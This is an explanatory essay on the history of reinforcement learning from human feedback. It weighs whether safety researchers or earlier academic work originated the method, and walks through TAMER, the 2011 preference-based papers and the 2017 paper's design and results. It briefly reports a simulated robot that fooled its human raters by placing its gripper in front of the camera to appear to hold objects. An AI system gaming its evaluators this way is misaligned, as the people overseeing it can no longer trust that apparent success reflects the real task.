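# The Origins of RLHF: AI Safety Invention or Academic Continuation

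## What RLHF is and the rival accounts of its origin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers still use RLHF, but it is now only one part of post-training, the work they do on a model after its initial training on text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

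People disagree about where RLHF came from. Some credit researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, above all Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Others say university researchers had been developing the method for years, and OpenAI and its partners scaled it up. The dispute is somewhat heated because RLHF helped make AI commercially successful, and whoever gets credit for the method may also get blamed for what followed.

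### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions and receives a number, the reward, in return. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes reward as a signal about the quality of an agent's behaviour, and reinforcement learning as learning to behave more successfully given that signal. The part of the agent that chooses actions is its policy. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks have no score, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward.

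*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), called "the 2017 paper" below, uses the example of scrambling an egg to show why that is hard. A robot with cameras and joint sensors would need a formula that turns their readings into a high number for a well scrambled egg and a low one for an egg that is burnt or on the floor. Almost nobody could write that formula, even though almost anyone can tell the difference by looking. A crude substitute, such as points for moving the whisk, might produce a robot that whisks an empty pan.

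RLHF replaces the formula with comparisons:

1. The robot makes some attempts, which at first are close to random.
2. A person watches short clips of two attempts and picks the better one.
3. A reward model, which is a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour, adjusts until its scores agree with the person's choices so far.
4. The robot practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward.
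5. The new attempts supply new clips, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 saves human time because the reward model stands in for the person, so the robot can practise for as long as it needs with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 human choices. Making those choices took one person less than an hour, while the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, and thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

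The robot learns to score well with a model of human approval, so it can learn the wrong behavior if people approve of it by mistake. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding something.

The steps are the same for a language model, but the material is text. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of writing to predict what comes next. That makes it fluent without making it helpful, because a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Developers therefore usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, without a reward model. In the RLHF stage, people compare two or more answers to the same request, the reward model learns to score answers, and the language model is the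 policy. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model learns from the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, and that companies have seldom released their reward models or let outsiders test them.

Three more terms come up often in arguments about RLHF's origin. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm, including catastrophic harm. Alignment is the part of that research aimed at getting a system to pursue what people intend, and the robot with the empty pan is a harmless example of its failure. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to regard advanced AI as one of the largest risks facing humanity, and some went to work on it.

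### The main dates, 2000 to 2022

- 2000: Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the goal that someone is pursuing from observations of what they do.
- 2001: Charles Isbell and colleagues train an agent on rewards that people give it directly.
- 2008: Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, present a way for a human trainer to teach an agent by evaluating its actions.
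- 2011: Riad Akrour and colleagues in France and Weiwei Cheng and colleagues in Germany independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards.
- 2017: In June, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, release the 2017 paper, with agents that play Atari games and control simulated robots.
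- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply the method to language models, with people choosing the best of four continuations of a text.
- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, use comparisons between pairs of summaries to train a model that summarises.
- 2021: The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" starts to catch on, partly through a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.
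- 2022: OpenAI releases InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and in November ChatGPT.

Nobody seriously contests these dates. The argument is over which of them counts as the beginning.

### The safety-origin account

The most official statement of this account comes from the US government. In April 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Its online biography of him, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), says that he "pioneered work on" RLHF and calls the method "a foundational technical AI safety technique". The US Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, used the same words.

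Others have made stronger claims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano in November 2026. In the written introduction to *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says that Christiano "invented RLHF", but in the spoken introduction he says that Christiano "helped invent" it. The blogger Scott Alexander has counted RLHF among the achievements of the effective altruism movement.

Sources closer to the work describe Christiano's role more carefully. In September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the foundation announced that he had "contributed foundational work on" RLHF. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* used nearly the same phrase. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and that Christiano used to advise, makes the narrowest claim. Its profile *Paul Christiano* credits him with leading the research on the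 2017 paper. The claim concerns one paper with six authors at two companies, and it is the easiest of all these statements to check.

Most of this is weak historical evidence. The sources are appointment notices, a staff profile and a podcast introduction, whose writers wanted to present Christiano well and had no reason to review the papers from 2011. They do establish that informed people, including his former employer, consider his role large.

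The coverage from 2017 is better evidence, because nobody knew then that the method would lead to a famous product. The Register, a technology news site, used the safety framing in its headline, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), more than five years before ChatGPT. It was following the researchers' lead. OpenAI's announcement opened with the aim of building safe AI systems and presented the project as typical of its safety team's work. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduced it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. So the safety label predates the method's fame, whatever else is wrong with the safety-origin account.

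### The continuity account

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of RLHF as a continuation of academic work. It traces RLHF "in its modern guise" to preference-based reinforcement learning and credits the two groups of 2011. It also describes an older line of work that preceded those groups, going back to 2001, in which people rewarded, advised or criticised an agent directly.

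They also point to the change in terminology, which strongly supports their case. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the older academic term for their method, not "RLHF". The new name came later, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues it at first meant the same thing. A search for "RLHF" therefore finds a literature that seems to start at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because the name started there.

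Kaufmann and colleagues admit that the terms "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "RLHF" are hard to separate, so their survey doesn't simply show that academics did it first. Some researchers reserve "preference-based" for methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, and associate RLHF with a separate reward model and deep neural networks. Others, including Christiano and colleagues, count reward learning as part of the older field. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category, since it now uses corrections and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons. They also have a stake in the question, because Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, co-wrote the 2011 paper by Cheng's group. That doesn't make their genealogy wrong, but they are no more neutral than the OpenAI Foundation.

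The best evidence that RLHF continued earlier academic work comes from the people credited with inventing it in the rival account. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their basic approach "has been considered previously", and OpenAI said publicly that it had "scaled up" earlier work.

Some institutions trace RLHF much further back. When Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, ACM cited ChatGPT's use of RLHF as a major recent achievement of the field. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, from the US agency that had funded Barto, lists RLHF chatbots first among the things that rest on the two men's work. NSF's account of the origin differs from that of another arm of the US government. It is true, but it would be equally true of any use of reinforcement learning, and it leaves open who thought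 of using people's comparisons in training. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the idea of measuring preferences back to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, and their account has the same limitation.

Brad Knox, the first author of *TAMER*, is hard to place on either side. His statement appears in *Brad Knox*, a page on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He writes there that his dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin "pioneered" the RLHF approach, the same verb NIST used for Christiano, and that most of his research career has been about alignment. If that is a fair description of work he began in the 2000s, then academics and safety researchers were never two separate groups. But he wrote this description after alignment had become a prominent field, to explain to a safety organisation why he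 cares about safety.

### Four questions instead of one

"Pioneered", "invented" and "contributed foundational work" each combine several claims. "Who invented RLHF?" is easier to answer as four questions: who had the method first, who made it work at scale, why they did it, and what difference it made. The answers can involve different people, and evidence that settles one question may not help answer another.

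Which paper came first depends on how the method is defined. If it means training an agent on human approval of any kind, it existed by 2001. If it means learning from comparisons, it dates from 2011. If it must include a reward model that learns from comparisons and a policy that trains against it, settling the date requires comparing the algorithms. The 2017 paper states that its algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as papers that Akrour's group published in 2012 and 2014. Dates alone do not establish influence, because an earlier paper can anticipate a later one without having shaped it.

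Credit for scale depends on how hard the experimental tasks were and how much human time they took. Christiano and colleagues named scale as their key contribution. But researchers scaled up the method twice, first from small test problems to Atari games in 2017 and then from games to language between 2019 and 2022, and the second group was partly different. Someone could give OpenAI full credit for scale and no credit for being first.

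The useful evidence about motive is what people wrote at the time and who employed and funded them. Even a single page can support both a safety motive and an ordinary engineering one. The introduction to the 2017 paper mentions worries about misaligned AI, but it also says that doing without a hand-written reward would greatly expand the possible impact of deep reinforcement learning, which any ambitious engineer might want. Later teaching material is also mixed. In his slides, Lambert says people made RLHF because many goals are easy to judge but hard to write down, and he doesn't mention danger. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies his textbook, the RLHF Book, links the central place of preferences to an alignment community that wanted AI to pursue things like "human values". Both explanations can be true, but neither shows who was first, since people often take up an old technique for a new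 reason.

The hardest question is what difference it all made, because answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without a given piece of work. Old papers contain little evidence about that. The relevant evidence is whether other groups were close to the same result, how much better RLHF makes a language model than supervised fine-tuning alone, and what informed people have estimated since. A contribution to AI progress can also bring blame as well as credit. *What just happened?*, a recent forum essay, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities. A narrower version, the acceleration argument, is that RLHF's main effect was to make AI more profitable and speed its development. Christiano argued against that view in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, though people often cite the essay in support of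 it. The size of the effect doesn't follow from the answers to the other three questions, since a team may have brought ChatGPT forward by years without inventing anything, or invented everything only a few months before its nearest rival would have.

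## Learning from human ratings and preferences before 2017

If RLHF must include a reward model learned from comparisons and a policy trained against it, then it dates back to at least 2011, when *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described such a system. They tested it on a simulated robot in a maze, with a computer rule in place of the human judge. In 2008, real people in Texas had trained Tetris programs by signalling approval and disapproval, but they gave ratings instead of comparisons, and the programs didn't do reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

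### Roots in psychology and economics

Some of the ideas behind RLHF are older than computers, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace them through psychology and economics. Psychology contributed the idea of training by reward. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) took the word "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on animals, where it means rewarding behaviour that gets gradually closer to the target.

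The idea of utility, a number for how much someone wants an outcome, came from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of such a number. Anyone who turns people's choices into a score relies on something like this result, even though real choices often break the conditions. In statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 turns the scores of two items into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other.

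None of this involves a machine that acts and then changes how it acts. That came with the reinforcement learning researchers.

### TAMER and live ratings

In Knox and Stone's 2008 system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a trainer watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad" as it acts. Earlier researchers, including Isbell's group, had fed human rewards straight into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Knox and Stone put a model in between that learned to predict the trainer's signal. They presented this model as TAMER's distinguishing feature, and it is recognisably a reward model.

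In their Tetris version, the agent describes the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Placing a piece changes those numbers. The model multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is its prediction of the trainer's signal. When the real signal arrives, every weight moves a little to reduce the error:

new weight = old weight + step size × (actual signal − predicted signal) × change in that number

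To choose a move, the agent looks one piece ahead, predicts the trainer's signal for every legal placement, and takes the one with the highest prediction. It ignores a lack of feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

TAMER differs most from RLHF in how it chooses actions. A reinforcement learning agent tries to collect the most reward over time, so it will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A TAMER agent only tries to get the best human feedback on its next action. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who approves of an action has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't have to. They wrote that their algorithm should not be seen as reinforcement learning in the textbook sense. Someone who thinks the "RL" in RLHF is essential therefore has a decent case for not counting TAMER as a direct ancestor, or at least for treating it as half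 of the method. By 2013 Knox and Stone also had agents that tried to maximize human reward over the long term, but plain TAMER was still better at many complex tasks.

Nine people trained the Tetris agents. Five knew AI well and four had no background in computer science. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the closest comparable program without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50. With thousands of games to practise on, however, the best programs without trainers cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

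In 2009 Knox and Stone added Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two steep hills until it has enough speed to get out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge a single action, so they spread the credit for each key press over whatever the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people trained agents. On average, these agents beat a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, and then the conventional learner caught up. Agents from the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the conventional learner.

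Training an agent took people little time. In their instructions for Tetris trainers without a computing background, Knox and Stone (2009) allowed about ten minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment itself.

These results are limited evidence that machines can learn human values. In the 2009 experiments, the researchers asked the human trainers to aim for the highest score in the game, which the computer could already measure. This made the results easy to check, but the experiments did not test how TAMER would perform with a goal that existed only in the trainer's head.

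### Two papers at the same conference

The two founding papers of preference-based reinforcement learning appeared in 2011, in the same volume of a European machine learning conference's proceedings. Only one looks much like RLHF.

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) used comparisons between single actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. In a given situation, their program simulates what follows from each available action several times. When one action does reliably better than another, the program records a preference for it. A separate small model for each pair of actions learns to predict the winner, and the program counts these predictions as votes to rank all the actions. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the cycle repeats with that policy.

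This system learns to rank actions, so it has no reward model. It also doesn't learn from people's preferences. In the first set of experiments, balancing a pendulum and driving the mountain car, the preferences came from ordinary numerical rewards. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether comparisons make better use of the same simulations. An existing method learned only from situations with one clearly best action, and these became rarer as the researchers raised the number of available actions from 3 to 17. The preference method could also learn from comparing two mediocre actions, so its success rate stayed about the same while the existing method's fell.

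Their second experiment shows better why anyone would want preferences at all. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated cancer patients. To do so they had to pick eight separate scores, including a reward of −60 for the patient's death. Cheng and colleagues thought −60 was arbitrary, and it's hard to disagree. They replaced the scores with a rule:

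- A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient doesn't.
- If the patient survives both, a treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both tumour size and the worst level of toxicity.
- Otherwise the program draws no conclusion.

Cheng and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 others. It balanced tumour size and toxicity better than any random mixture of fixed doses could. A rule supplied the comparisons. A doctor could have supplied them instead, and Cheng and colleagues mentioned feedback from human experts as a reason for the research, but no doctor took part.

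In 2012 the group turned this into a more general framework, using chess annotations as an example of feedback that already exists. Commentators mark a blunder with "??" and an excellent move with "!!" without specifying how many points separate the two.

Akrour and colleagues compared whole runs, and their system is the one that resembles RLHF. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. A model learns to score runs to match the rankings. The robot then practises by itself, using the model's scores, until it has a new policy to demonstrate. RLHF uses the same loop, except that people usually compare pairs of clips instead of ranking runs.

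The scoring works on a summary of what the robot experienced. The program sorts the readings from the robot's sensors and motors into groups of similar readings, then records the share of time the robot spent in each group. Suppose there are only two groups, "near a wall" and "in the open", and the robot spent 70% of a run near a wall. The run becomes the list u = (0.7, 0.3), and its score is

J(u) = 0.7 × w₁ + 0.3 × w₂

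The program picks the weights w₁ and w₂ so that, in every pair, the run the expert preferred scores higher by a margin of at least 1:

J(preferred run) − J(other run) ≥ 1

If no set of weights can satisfy every comparison, the method allows some violations and penalizes each one. The resulting weights define a very simple reward model.

The robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 adjustable numbers. The program randomly changed those numbers, ran each altered version, scored the run with the model and kept the best version. It also gave a bonus to behaviour unlike anything in the earlier demonstrations, so that the robot would keep exploring. Akrour's group counted this kind of direct search for a good policy as a branch of reinforcement learning. That label is open to dispute because the changes are random, but less so than for TAMER, since the search takes whole runs into account.

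Six years before the 2017 paper, Akrour and colleagues measured how much a reward model could reduce the number of questions to the expert. In the maze, the robot's eight infrared sensors reached only six centimetres, so most places away from the walls looked the same to it. With the learned model, it reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. When the program instead consulted the expert about every candidate, it took 140. In another task, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the model cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

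The expert, however, was a formula. In the maze, it ranked runs higher if they got closer to the target or reached it sooner. For the pair of robots, it counted the tiles they had explored together. Using a formula was a sensible way to repeat each experiment 41 times, but a human expert can get bored or change their mind. The paper also aimed to avoid simulators, which work poorly for swarms of cheap robots, yet all its results came from a simulator.

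### Fewer questions, shorter clips and mistaken experts

Because each comparison requires a person's attention, much of the research after 2011 focused on reducing the number needed. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the program work out which run would be most useful to ask about and show that one next.

A few comparisons never pin down the weights exactly. Many different sets of weights agree with the answers so far, and each set amounts to a guess about what the expert wants. For a candidate run u, the program considers those guesses and asks how good the better of two runs would be, the candidate or the current best:

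expected utility of selection = average over all guesses w of max(J(u), J(current best))

Showing the expert a run is useless if it scores slightly below the current best under every guess about the expert's preferences. But a run that scores far above the current best under some guesses is worth asking about, even if it scores badly under others. Computing this average exactly takes too long, so the program approximates it with two representative guesses, one for each answer the expert might give.

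Akrour and colleagues took this idea from research on recommendation systems and on tools that help a user find a good visual effect. In one such tool, from 2008, the user ranks images, and the program fits a model of the user's taste and uses it to help choose the next image. The tool had most of the RLHF loop, but no agent acting in an environment.

*APRIL* compared its preference method with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy on its second round in a version of the cancer problem, and after about seven rounds on the mountain car. The preference method caught up after about 15 comparisons in both cases. Each comparison provides one bit of information, better or not better, and nobody has to know how to do the task. Akrour and colleagues wrote that they "emulated" the expert's preferences, again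 with simple rules, so that others could reproduce the results.

A whole run is hard to judge because part of it may be good and part of it terrible. Akrour's group raised this problem in both 2011 and 2012 and left it for later work. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), at Oregon State University, used shorter pieces in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their agent showed an expert two short runs that began from the same situation, and the expert picked one. This looks a lot like the pairs of clips in the 2017 paper, but the learning method is different. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind. Their program tracks how probable different targets are given the answers, and chooses its questions to find the target quickly. They reported that this worked on four benchmark problems. The judge was artificial here too.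 According to Christiano and colleagues, the answers came from the same statistical model that the program was fitting, which made the test a very favorable one.

In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag addressed the errors that arise when an expert makes a mistake or loses interest. That same year, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, they tested their method on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, as well as in simulation. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues had the computer present pairs of solutions to a user, whose only task was to choose between them. The computer estimated both what the user wanted and how competent the user was at judging.

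By 2014, academics had published designs with all the main parts of RLHF: human comparisons, a learned model of what the person wants, a policy improved using that model, and some allowance for human error. The 2017 paper credits this work.

### What the researchers wanted

The problem these researchers had in common was that useful rewards are hard to write down, but they ran into it in different places.

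Knox and Stone were concerned that teaching a learning agent took programming skill, which few people have. Demonstrating a task can be just as demanding. Most people can't pilot a helicopter, but they can often tell when someone is piloting one badly, so they could still train an agent by judging its flying. RLHF also relies on people's ability to judge tasks they can't do themselves.

Akrour and colleagues worked on swarms, in which many simple robots produce a result that none of them could produce alone. The engineer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what a single robot should do, and can't demonstrate it either. They compared this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets its job done. An expert can still watch the attempts and say which was better.

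Safety comes up in this work as a concern about accidents during training. In 2009 Knox and Stone wrote that a self-driving agent shouldn't learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians, and human feedback was meant to reduce the number of such accidents. Neither the TAMER papers of 2008 and 2009 nor the preference papers of 2011 and 2012 discuss the possibility of a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

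Even so, some of the thinking is close to alignment research. In 2008 Knox and Stone removed the environment's reward and let the trainer alone decide what counted as correct behaviour. They added that, for agents that serve people, the right policy sometimes depends on what a particular person prefers. This similarity makes it easier to accept Knox's recent description of his career as mostly alignment research, although he and Stone gave ordinary reasons for the work at the time.

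### An organised field

The researchers behind these projects knew their work was related. On their conference poster for *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues grouped their own work with Knox's and Wilson's as examples of the same approach in robotics. In her lecture slides *Programmation*, Sebag (2015) described programming as having moved from writing specifications to supplying examples to giving feedback. The earliest feedback project she listed was a 1996 attempt to improve the taste of coffee. Both documents predate the 2017 paper, so they can't have been written to claim a share of ChatGPT's success, which makes them better evidence of a continuous line of research than later accounts.

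In 2017 Christian Wirth, Riad Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Johannes Fürnkranz published *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They sorted the existing methods by what the expert compares (actions, states or whole runs) and by what the program learns from the answers (a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a utility function). By then the field had enough papers to sort this way. Akrour came from the French group of 2011 and Fürnkranz from the German one, so researchers who had started separately were now surveying the field together. Akrour had moved to Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz worked, after his doctorate.

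Since ChatGPT came out, Knox and Hüllermeier have both tied their early work to RLHF. Akrour, who arguably has the best claim of the three to have invented it, has been more reserved, at least in how he introduces himself. In the slides for his talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) gives the topic of his 2014 doctorate as "Preference-based Reinforcement Learning". The title combines the name of his 2014 paper with the newer phrase "human feedback", but he does not claim to have invented RLHF when he summarizes his career.

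### Priority, influence and scale

The published record shows fairly clearly who was first, but not who influenced whom. Cheng's group and Akrour's group arrived at the idea of learning from preferences independently, and Christiano and his co-authors might have done the same and found the earlier papers afterwards. They cited Akrour's work, so they knew about it by the time they published, but they might have built the same thing without it.

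The early results also do not show that these methods would have worked on harder problems, and some of the evidence suggests they would not have. When Akrour and colleagues tried to predict the expert's preferences directly from the numbers inside the robot's neural network, the model learned very little. They needed the summary of sensor readings, and the number of groups in that summary grows exponentially as the groups get finer. They called this the main limitation of their approach. With eight sensors and two motors they could keep the number of groups below 1,000, but a video game screen has thousands of pixels. Many other preference methods needed an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action, which is often unavailable and hard to learn.

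TAMER's performance also levelled off, at about 66 lines. Knox and Stone noted that some of the programs that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines used the same kind of simple weighted sum. They suspected that the way TAMER updated its weights limited its performance, or that a weighted sum was too crude to capture a person's judgement.

These limits may have come from the period more than from the methods. Neural networks that learned to play Atari games from the screen only arrived in 2013, after most of this work, and Knox and Stone had already named multi-layer neural networks as a possible replacement for their weighted sum. A version of TAMER with a deep neural network appeared in September 2017, three months after the 2017 paper, so its success doesn't show what the academics would have achieved without that paper.

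## What the 2017 paper added

Christiano and colleagues combined deep neural networks with components that academics had already published. Comparing each part of their algorithm with its predecessors shows what they added.

### Three processes running at once

The system trains the policy, collects comparisons of short clips, and trains the reward model at the same time, with no process waiting for the others. In some earlier systems, including one for training a powered prosthesis, the agent learned only while a person was giving it feedback. That would have been impractical for an Atari agent, which trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Kaufmann and colleagues consider the independence of the three processes key to making RLHF practical, and made it one of the criteria for inclusion in their survey.

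The clips last one to two seconds. The person can prefer either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program throws the pair away. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. Adding those numbers up gives the clip a total, R, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two totals into a prediction of what the person will choose:

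P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here exp(R) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Suppose the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person will prefer clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one will beat the other.

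The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

People also press the wrong key. The researchers assumed that 10% of the time the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to

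0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

The correction matters mainly when the totals are far apart. With totals of 12 and 2, the plain formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that someone picks the worse clip. People who compare clips with the arrow keys for an hour will make mistakes more often than that. With the correction, the chance never falls below 5%.

To train the reward model, the program uses the cross-entropy loss, which is a penalty for each comparison:

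loss = −log(probability the model gave to the clip the person chose)

Under the plain formula, totals of 2 and 1 give a penalty of 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. For a tie, the penalty is the average of the two. The program then adjusts the network to make the sum of the penalties as small as it can. In the lopsided example, one wrong key press would add a penalty of 10 under the plain formula but only 3 with the correction, so a single mistake has less effect on the network.

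This part of the method has a long history. The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and psychology has a more general rule, the Luce-Shepard rule. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues described the Luce-Shepard rule as one of the two usual ways to model a person's unreliable preferences, but they used a third, in which people make mistakes only when two options are fairly close in value. The 2017 paper's flat 10% also allows for mistakes on easy comparisons, which seems more realistic for paid raters working through thousands of clips.

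### Deciding what to ask

The reward model in the 2017 paper is an ensemble of three networks. Each learns from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the system puts their predictions on the same scale and then averages them. The predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there isn't.

The program uses those differences to choose its questions. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, a pair is worth showing if the three networks put the chance that the person prefers clip 1 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but probably not if all three put it at 0.7.

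Choosing questions by disagreement wasn't new either. Wilson and colleagues adapted it in 2012 from an older technique for training classifiers. Their program drew two guesses at the expert's intended policy, and queried the expert about a situation if the guesses led to clearly different behaviour. They also had a slower method that estimated how much each answer would change the program's estimate of that policy. On the mountain car problem, the slower method learned as much from 50 questions as random selection did from more than 500. But on two of their four problems, careful selection was only slightly better than random.

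The 2017 paper was arguably a step back in how it chose which comparisons to ask people about. It used disagreement among the networks, which shows that they are uncertain but not that an answer would help the policy. Akrour's group had tried to estimate that help directly. Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" and said that comparisons would ideally be chosen by the value of the information they provide. They cited Akrour's 2012 paper for this idea and left it to future work.

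### Keeping two networks in step

Deep networks made the policy learn from a reward that kept changing, because the reward model was still learning too. The older systems had mostly avoided this problem. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it partly by choosing reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. Both already existed, and the researchers mostly kept the settings that worked for ordinary tasks. They adjusted only a bonus in TRPO that keeps the agent trying varied actions.

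"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also varied the rate of comparisons during training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, to give the reward model initial training data. The rate of new comparisons then fell, reaching half its initial value by two million steps. Some later comparisons were still necessary because a better policy reaches situations that the earlier ones didn't cover. For Atari, the reward model trained on 500 comparisons before the policy started learning, since a policy that learns from an untrained reward model might develop bad behavior that later training can't correct.

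Christiano and colleagues also made the results more trustworthy by removing clues to the goal that simulators often contain. For example, an episode may end when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling is important even if it never sees a reward. In the Atari games, they covered the on-screen score with a black patch. The comparisons were then the agent's only guidance about what it was supposed to do.

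### Results on robots and games

Most experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. They ran each task with human comparisons, with comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, although learning was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a learned reward can be easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

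People's feedback was between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, depending on the task, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where people's feedback was clearly better. The instructions had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful.

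Atari was harder. The human raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied a good deal across the seven games:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or came close to training on the true score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, the program's comparisons eventually got near that level, but more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never got there, though the agents improved substantially.
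- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat ordinary training on the true score.

Human comparisons were usually as good as the program's or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the program. In Qbert, the agent trained with human raters never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the program's. The game's score only rewards passing other cars, which an agent driving at random seldom manages. The raters also gave credit for getting closer to passing one, so the agent got useful feedback much earlier.

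These numbers have some weaknesses. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the others average three runs for Atari or five for the robots. An author gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short. The raters also had written instructions, so to some extent they were applying a rule by eye instead of working out the goal themselves. In the BeamRider instructions, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. The instructions for Hopper, a one-legged robot, listed a first priority and a tiebreaker. The experiments are a fair test of whether people can pass a goal on to a machine, but they don't show much about goals that people can't put into words.

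The behaviours with no existing reward came closer to the method's real purpose. Besides the backflip, which took about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg using 800, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them using about 1,300. The Enduro agent managed this much of the time but got confused when the background changed. The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves, and readers can judge the results only from the videos, so the backflip, the paper's most famous demonstration, is also among its least controlled.

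### What happened when they removed parts

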